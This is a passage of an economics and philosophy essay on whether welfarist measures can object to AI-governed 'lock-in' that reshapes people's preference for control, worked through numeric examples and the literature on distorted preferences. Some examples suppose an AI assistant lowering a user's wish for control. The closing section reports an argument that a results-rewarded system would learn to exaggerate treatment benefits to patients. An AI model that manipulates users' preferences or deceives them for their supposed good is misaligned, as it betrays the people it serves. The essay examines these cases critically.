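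The reply is correct, and it gives a reason to oppose lock-in even if the people of B would be content, but it offers only limited protection against lock-in. Suppose lock-in would begin only after everyone now alive had died, and present people could raise their own consumption by agreeing to it. If each of them puts a weight of 0.5 on their descendants' control, they will agree in exchange for any consumption above 165 units (100 × e^0.5). This threshold would be the same even if their descendants numbered in the trillions, because it depends only on how much one generation cares about them.

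Parents will give something up to prevent B only if they want their children to be free, whether or not the children care about freedom. Parents who just want their children to be happy by the children's own standards may have no objection to B.

Some welfarists exclude preferences about other people's lives, so for them this concern doesn't count. Zwarthoed is one philosopher who sets such preferences aside. A planner can give the Smiths a more expensive car than the Joneses have without intruding on the Joneses, but she can't do the same for a wish that the Joneses change their religion. Avoiding intrusion seems a good reason to disregard people's wish that their descendants share their faith, but a poor reason to disregard a wish that their descendants can choose their own. An economist who wants to count only the second wish needs a rule that treats wishes for other people's freedom as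 special. It's hard to see how she could justify that rule without saying that freedom matters.

If she counts all such preferences, she must also count the wishes of people who want lock-in. The founders of B may care deeply that their values survive them, which is as much a lifetime-transcending interest as anyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse's religious believer may care more about his children's faith than most parents care about their children's right to vote. If most people in a generation felt as he does and agreed on which values to preserve, present preferences would favour lock-in.

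### The value of keeping the choice open

Welfarists can also reply that if we don't know what later generations will want, we should avoid choices they can't reverse. This reply doesn't depend on how much present people care about freedom. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that it can be worth postponing an irreversible development, such as building on wild land, if we will later learn more about its costs and benefits, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The benefit of waiting is a kind of option value.

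David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), applied similar reasoning to uncertainty about one's own tastes. A person picks a menu now and will choose from it later. If her preferences over menus meet certain conditions, one can describe her as giving each menu M the value

V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

where the sum runs over the tastes s that she might turn out to have, and the maximum is over the options x on the menu. A longer menu is never worse, and it is better if she might want one of the added options. In *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995), Arrow suggested that economists could understand the value of freedom in this way.

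Suppose there are two options, later generations are equally likely to want either, and getting what they want is worth 1. Fixing one option now has an expected value of 0.5, while leaving the choice open has a value of 1 because they will pick the one they want. So the option value is 0.5, and a welfarist should be willing to give up something to keep the choice open.

Now suppose that fixing the option also fixes what later generations want. They will want the option they have, so the value is 1 whether we fix it or not, and the option value is zero. If fixing the option shapes later wants with probability q and otherwise leaves them alone, the option value is 0.5 × (1 − q). When q is 0.8, that is 0.1. The more reliably a regime shapes what later generations want, the less value a welfarist would place on stopping it from making a permanent choice for them.

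Kreps's formula doesn't cover this case, because it uses the same list of possible tastes for every menu. The person choosing a menu is unsure what she will want, but she assumes that her choice won't affect what she will want. That assumption is reasonable for somebody choosing a restaurant, but not for a generation choosing its children's schools and rulers.

For A and B, the result again depends on whether people enjoy control or only suffer from lacking it. Suppose the next generation is equally likely to have a β of 1.5 or 0.3 if nobody shapes it. If it keeps control, it will stay in A with a β of 1.5 and move to B with a β of 0.3.

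| | If people enjoy control | If they only suffer from lacking it |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation keeps control and chooses | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| B is permanent, and nobody shapes β | 5.70 | 4.80 |
| B is permanent, and everyone grows up with a β of 0.3 | 5.70 | 5.40 |

Without preference-shaping, keeping the choice open is worth 0.20 under either assumption. With shaping, it is still worth 0.20 if people enjoy control, because a generation that might have enjoyed it never gets the chance. If people only suffer from lacking control, the permanent version of B is better by 0.40, since the rulers have removed most of the suffering. So the reply can still hold under preference-shaping, but only if we assume that people enjoy control, which economists can't test by observing choices.

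Zwarthoed reaches a similar result for resources. If parents raise their children to have preferences that take few resources to satisfy, but also teach them to think critically, the children may later revise those preferences, so the parents must save enough to make that possible. If parents instead condition their children never to want more, this reason for saving disappears. Similarly, the founders of B would have to leave their descendants a way to regain control only if those descendants might come to want it.

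She thinks welfarists still have reason to prefer the education that lets children change their minds. One of her arguments, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that people who can revise their preferences cope better in societies where technology, work and moral views keep changing. She acknowledges that this advantage depends on the kind of society the children will live in. Lock-in would keep at least the governing values constant, so B's residents would have less use for the ability to revise their own.

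Shaping people's preferences doesn't remove the option value that comes from uncertainty about facts. People in B still care about their rations, even though they may not care about control. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rulers will cut consumption from 300 units to 10, and that people could respond by returning to A's institutions and its 100 units. That option is worth 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, even to someone with a β of 0, who would give up about a fifth of her consumption for it.

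The rulers could teach her that no such danger exists, but that would be a false belief, which a welfarist can correct. They could also try to teach her to be content with 10 units. Zwarthoed doubts that people who think clearly would come to prefer too little food, since they could foresee the harm to their health. So a welfarist has a good reason to demand that people in B keep a way to take back control. It would have to exist before the lock-in, because nobody in B could create it afterwards.

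## Correcting distorted preferences and what the correction assumes

A person can end up with a β of 0.3 and a sincere preference for world B by adapting to powerlessness, by having an AI assistant lower her β, or by growing up after lock-in. In all three cases, welfarists can reply that economists should count the preferences people would have if nothing had distorted them, and that those preferences may still give control a weight of 1.5. This correction seems to need no separate agency term, because preferences remain the standard. But economists who use it have to distinguish distorted preferences from sound ones.

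### Informed preferences

The best-known correction is for missing information. Harsanyi counts what a person would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, considers this "ideal" standard too demanding and defends a milder one. He calls a preference informed if it rests on accurate information about the options and is reasonably consistent. For example, someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. How much information a person needs can vary with the choice.

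Information can change how people rank A and B. Suppose residents of B wrongly believe that people in A make only half of their society's decisions, while unelected officials make the rest.

| Weight on control (β) | Share of decisions she thinks people in A make | Utility she expects in A | Utility in B | World she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Half | 5.36 | 5.70 | B |
| 1.5 | All (the truth) | 6.11 | 5.70 | A |
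| 0.3 | Half | 4.76 | 5.70 | B |
| 0.3 | All (the truth) | 4.91 | 5.70 | B |

The facts change the mind of someone with a β of 1.5, but someone with a β of 0.3 can know everything about both worlds and still not want control. Her preferences are also consistent, so she meets both of Fumagalli's conditions, and an economist who follows him would rank B first.

Fumagalli says his conditions don't concern the psychological process by which people form their preferences. He is replying to the economist Robert Sugden and others, who object that theories like his assume a rational agent hidden inside each person, for which psychologists have found no evidence. Fumagalli answers that an economist can check whether a preference is informed and consistent without assuming such an agent. That is a good answer to Sugden, but it gives the economist no reason to object in the case of a well-informed resident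 of B, whose preference is unusual only in how she came to have it.

His argument for the two conditions doesn't help either. People with false beliefs often fail to reach their own goals, and people with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss. Neither problem affects the resident of B, who reaches her goals. The only complaint is that B's institutions gave her those goals.

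One could reply that she lacks information about what it is like to have control. But living in A might raise her β just as living in B lowers other people's, and we would need a further reason to call the first change learning and the second distortion.

Asking what a perfectly rational version of her would want doesn't settle the matter because, as Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference*, that version might have quite different interests. Satisfying the rational version's preferences could leave the actual woman indifferent or even upset. According to Fumagalli, theories of this kind therefore appeal to what the improved self would want for the actual one. Suppose the improved self has a β of 1.5 and would choose A for herself. She knows that the woman she is advising has a β of 0.3 and would score 4.91 in A and 5.70 in B, so she may well recommend B.

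### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from what people actually choose. In their framework, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Her choices may vary with what they call ancillary conditions, such as the order in which a form lists the options. These conditions can affect behaviour, but the analyst doesn't consider them relevant to welfare. If she picks whichever of x and y the form lists first, the analyst draws no conclusion about which is better for her.

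If people choose whichever of the two worlds, A or B, they have lived in, they don't unambiguously choose either. An economist can still calculate a lower and an upper bound for what people would accept in exchange for control. But what B offers in exchange falls between those bounds, as in the before-and-after test for advertising, so the framework doesn't rank the two worlds.

Bernheim and Rangel let analysts refine the ranking by discarding choices they have reason to distrust. An economist who discards the choices people make in B will rank A first, while one who discards the choices people make in A, where schools teach children to value self-government, will rank B first.

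In later work that Fumagalli describes, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake when the person misunderstood the options, given the information available to her, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Economists can test this by asking factual questions with checkable answers. A well-informed resident of B would answer all of them correctly, so none of her choices would count as mistakes.

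An economist who discarded them anyway would have to treat the woman's upbringing or AI assistant as an ancillary condition, like the order of options on a form. This assumes that its effect on β is irrelevant to her welfare. Bernheim and Rangel's framework can't be used to test that assumption because, as Bernheim explains, it defines welfare directly by people's choices and involves no claim about their well-being or underlying goals.

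### Correcting willingness to pay

Government agencies that compare costs and benefits usually rely on willingness to pay. Adler and Posner (1999), in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defended this practice as a reasonable way to promote welfare if people's preferences are undistorted or if agencies can reconstruct what undistorted preferences would be. Adler and Posner (2000), in *Implementing Cost-Benefit Analysis When Preferences Are Distorted*, proposed several corrections. Agencies could work out what people would pay if they were informed or had not adapted to their circumstances, discount preferences for things that are objectively bad, and take account of differences in wealth.

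The running example shows why an agency might need more than one of these. Someone with 100 units and a β of 1.5 would pay 78 units for control, and so would someone with 300 units and a β of 0.3. An agency that saw only the price couldn't tell that the first person is poorer but cares much more about control.

Suppose the agency finds out that the second person lives in B and decides that she has adapted. It replaces her β of 0.3 with 1.5, which raises the price from 78 to 233. Moving to A would cost her 200 units, so the agency now recommends a move it would have rejected before. That recommendation depends on the choice of 1.5. The agency might say that this is what her β would be if she had never adapted to B, but then she would have grown up somewhere else and adapted to that place.

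Adler and Posner define a preference as distorted when satisfying it doesn't make the person better off. By this definition, a government agency has to know whether control would be good for a person before it can say that the price she puts on it is too low. The corrected price depends on that judgement, so it can't also be evidence for it.

### Opportunities and agreements

Sugden thinks economists cannot reconstruct people's true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that economists instead judge people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, which does not require correcting anyone's preferences.

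A person clearly has more opportunity if she can get everything she could get before and something else besides. An individual in A has control but can't have 300 units, so by this test she has neither more nor less opportunity than an individual in B. As a population, however, people in A have both options because they can vote to move to B, while people in B can't vote to move to A. A therefore ranks first, even if everyone's β is 0.3.

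An economist who reaches that result makes no claim about anyone's true preferences. But most residents of B do not care about being able to return to A. If she counts that option as a benefit to them, she gives their power to choose more weight than they do, as would a planner with a separate term for agency.

Sugden also wants economists to recommend rules that everyone could accept as serving their own interests. Everyone with a β of 1.5 would accept A, and everyone with a β of 0.3 would accept B. If people didn't know which β they would have, and both were equally likely, control would have an expected weight of 0.9. That is less than the 1.10 they would gain from consumption, so they would agree to B. But the odds aren't fixed, because people who grow up in A are much more likely to have the higher β.

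Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, develops Harsanyi's idea of extended preferences, which does cover people who have different preferences in different worlds. An extended preference is a preference between lives, such as between being a typical resident of A with that resident's tastes and being a typical resident of B with that resident's tastes. Adler would have economists pool the extended preferences that everyone would have if fully informed and fully rational, leaving out concerns that don't bear on how well a life goes. One life is at least as good as another only if everyone would rank it at least as high under these conditions. This cautious rule gives no ranking of A and B if fully informed people still disagree about how much is missing from a life without control.

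### What counts as an acceptable history

An economist who wants to restore the higher β therefore has to say which ways of forming a preference are acceptable. She might ask whether people would approve of how they came to want what they want. The usual definition of manipulation includes this test. It works fairly well for an adult who still remembers what she cared about before her assistant changed her preferences over the past year.

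It works badly for someone who grew up in B. An education that teaches her to be content without control can also teach her to approve of that education. Her approval is then another preference produced by the same education, and asking whether she approves of her approval repeats the problem.

The economist could set stricter conditions, requiring that people heard from rival sources, that they could have changed their minds, and that nobody who shaped their preferences stood to gain from the result. World A would largely meet these conditions and B would not. Critics reply that these conditions already assume a commitment to agency, because they require that people have a part in making up their own minds. The residents of B never asked for these conditions, so the commitment can't have come from their preferences. On this view, the welfarist rejects a separate agency term but still relies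 on agency to choose which preferences to count.

### Preferences as evidence of well-being

Welfarists can answer this without valuing agency. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that people's preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. They deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, since people may care about others or hold false beliefs. Economists would then need a standard for how people form preferences only to judge when those preferences are good evidence.

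Suppose an economist starts out thinking B is equally likely to be better or worse than A for a certain woman. If the woman would say she prefers B 80 percent of the time when it is better for her and 20 percent of the time when it is worse, hearing her say so should raise the economist's estimate of the chance that B is better for her to 80 percent. But if her upbringing would make her say it 95 percent of the time in either case, her answer is no evidence of whether B is better for her, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

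This standard differs from independence. If a tutor reliably taught children to want what was good for them, the children's preferences would be excellent evidence, even if they had no say in forming them. And someone who has thought everything through by herself can still be wrong about what is good for her.

The standard can also count against control. The table compares an economist who corrects β with a planner who leaves it unchanged and adds a separate term of 1.2.

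| How people came to have their β | Actual β | Corrected β | Corrected preferences favour | Actual preferences plus 1.2 favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system lowered it | 0.3 | 1.5 | A | A |
| They formed it under good conditions | 0.3 | 0.3 | B | A |
| A politician frightened them into raising it | 1.5 | 0.3 | B | A |

In the first row, both give A a score of 6.11 and overrule people who unanimously prefer B, so this case alone doesn't distinguish the correction from a separate agency term. The other two rows do, because someone who wanted to add weight to control would have no reason to accept those results.

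So the critics are wrong that a standard for preferences has to add weight to control. But this helps welfarists less than it seems to. An economist who discards what the woman in B says is back at 50 percent and still has no evidence that A is better. She needs another source for the 1.5 in the first row. She could ask people in A, but their teachers may also have taught them to want control whether or not it was good for them.

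She therefore needs some idea of what is good for people that doesn't come from the preferences she is checking. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch explains that Hausman relies on platitudes for this, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Economists can use these to recognise when people judge their own interests well, without first settling on a philosophical theory. Hersch suggests treating platitudes as claims that people commonly agree on, which one could find by asking enough people. "It is good for people to run their own lives" would probably count as a platitude in A, but not in B.

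Hersch objects that platitudes also support other measures, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy statistics, and that Hausman's account doesn't show which measure to follow when they conflict. The measures could easily conflict in B, where people may be healthy and satisfied. Fumagalli also doubts that we can tell whether preferences are good evidence of well-being without some theory of what well-being is.

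An economist who takes this route can count control as part of what makes a life go well, rank A first and still be a welfarist. But she can no longer say that people's preferences already include the value of control. She now treats those preferences as evidence of that value, and where the evidence is poor she has to rely on her own view of what is good for people.

### Something people want and a condition on their wants

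Perrier distinguishes two roles for autonomy that both sides of this dispute tend to treat as one. Autonomy can be something people want, and it can be a condition under which people form their preferences or let someone else act on them. In the formula u = ln c + βa, the term βa represents control as something people want. The condition determines which β an economist may put into the formula, but it isn't itself a term in it.

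Meeting the condition and having control are separate. Someone who thinks carefully, hears all sides and decides she would rather let AI systems govern meets the condition but lacks control. Someone in A who loves voting only because she was manipulated has control but doesn't meet the condition. The original welfarist reply is strong against a critic who says that economists ignore something people want, because economists can add the term βa. But we can't tell from the size of β whether people came to want it in an acceptable way.

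Perrier's model combines both roles in a single welfare function, so satisfying a manipulated preference is worth less to a person. This claim is stronger than Hausman and McPherson need, since they could disregard such a preference as poor evidence. Perrier defends it by arguing that the benefit of a choice depends partly on whether the person made it freely, and that people value autonomy for its own sake. People's preference for autonomy supports the second reason, but that reason again treats autonomy as an object of preference, so it doesn't apply to someone who has stopped wanting it.

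An even stronger claim is that people's preferences matter because they express agency. If so, an economist who used manipulated preferences to justify taking away people's control would undermine her own reason for consulting preferences. The philosopher Jules Coleman comes close to saying this in *The Grounds of Welfare* (2003), a review of Kaplow and Shavell's book. He asks why it is valuable for people to get what they want when it brings them no joy or is bad for them. He argues that people are planning agents, who lead their lives instead of just having things happen to them. Being able to act on one's preferences matters for that reason, and "not because people have a taste for autonomy".

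Coleman's review supports only part of the stronger claim. His point is about acting on one's preferences, and AI systems could satisfy all of a B resident's preferences without her acting on them. He also thinks welfare is better understood through people's interests, including their interest in autonomy, than through their preferences. So he gives a reason to think control matters for people who don't want it, but he doesn't show that agency is what makes satisfying a preference valuable. A welfarist could say that satisfying a preference is valuable because people enjoy the result or simply because they want it. Coleman finds both explanations inadequate, but says he can't develop his alternative in detail in a short review.

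His account also leaves open the hard case of the woman who carefully decides to let AI systems govern. She is making a plan for her life and carrying it out. Respecting her as a planning agent could mean letting her go ahead, or it could mean protecting her ability to make later plans.

### The costs of correcting and of not correcting

An economist who corrects preferences has to tell well-informed, contented people that they are wrong about their own good. This invites the charge of paternalism, which is most serious when those making the correction have power over the people they correct. The rulers of B could use the same method to correct β downwards, claiming that a wish for control is a leftover from the schools of A. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, whom Fumagalli discusses, argue that economists often cannot determine which of a person's conflicting preferences is the true one.

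The economist can at least work out how sure she should be before overruling people's preferences. Suppose the worth of control to their well-being is either 0.3, as they say, or 1.5. If she overrules them by choosing A and the true value is 0.3, each person loses 0.80. If she chooses B and the true value is 1.5, each person loses 0.40. On average, overruling them makes them better off only if the probability that the value is 1.5 is more than about two thirds. That threshold would be somewhat lower if she also counted the chance for people in A to change their minds later. Even so, suspecting that someone's preferences have an unusual history isn't enough to justify overruling them.

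Correcting the measure also doesn't commit her to forcing A on anyone. She could conclude that B's residents are worse off than they think and recommend only that the rulers stop shaping residents' preferences, allow rival sources of information and hold regular votes on whether to restore A's institutions. Some residents would object even to that, but it would interfere with them much less than moving them to A.

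However, an uncorrected measure counts engineered contentment as good and creates an incentive to produce it. Rulers who lower β from 1.5 to 0.3 before asking for people's consent save 313 units per person, and a measure based on actual preferences records no loss.

AI companies face a similar choice when they decide what to train their systems to do. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that developers should judge systems by results, such as whether a treatment works, instead of by approval. They admit that this creates a "paternalism loophole". Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system rewarded for results would learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits for the patients' own good. They propose making honesty a constraint that the system may not break, even to get better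 results.

Welfarists could treat agency in the same way, by forbidding manipulation without giving control any extra weight. This would avoid much of the paternalism, because nobody would have to decide what people should want, and adults could still choose B if they came to prefer it by methods they accepted. But it could leave some people worse off, since a patient who hears the honest version may give up a treatment that would have helped her. It would also be hard to apply to children in B, who can't yet accept or refuse the methods that shape them, so someone else would have to judge those methods.
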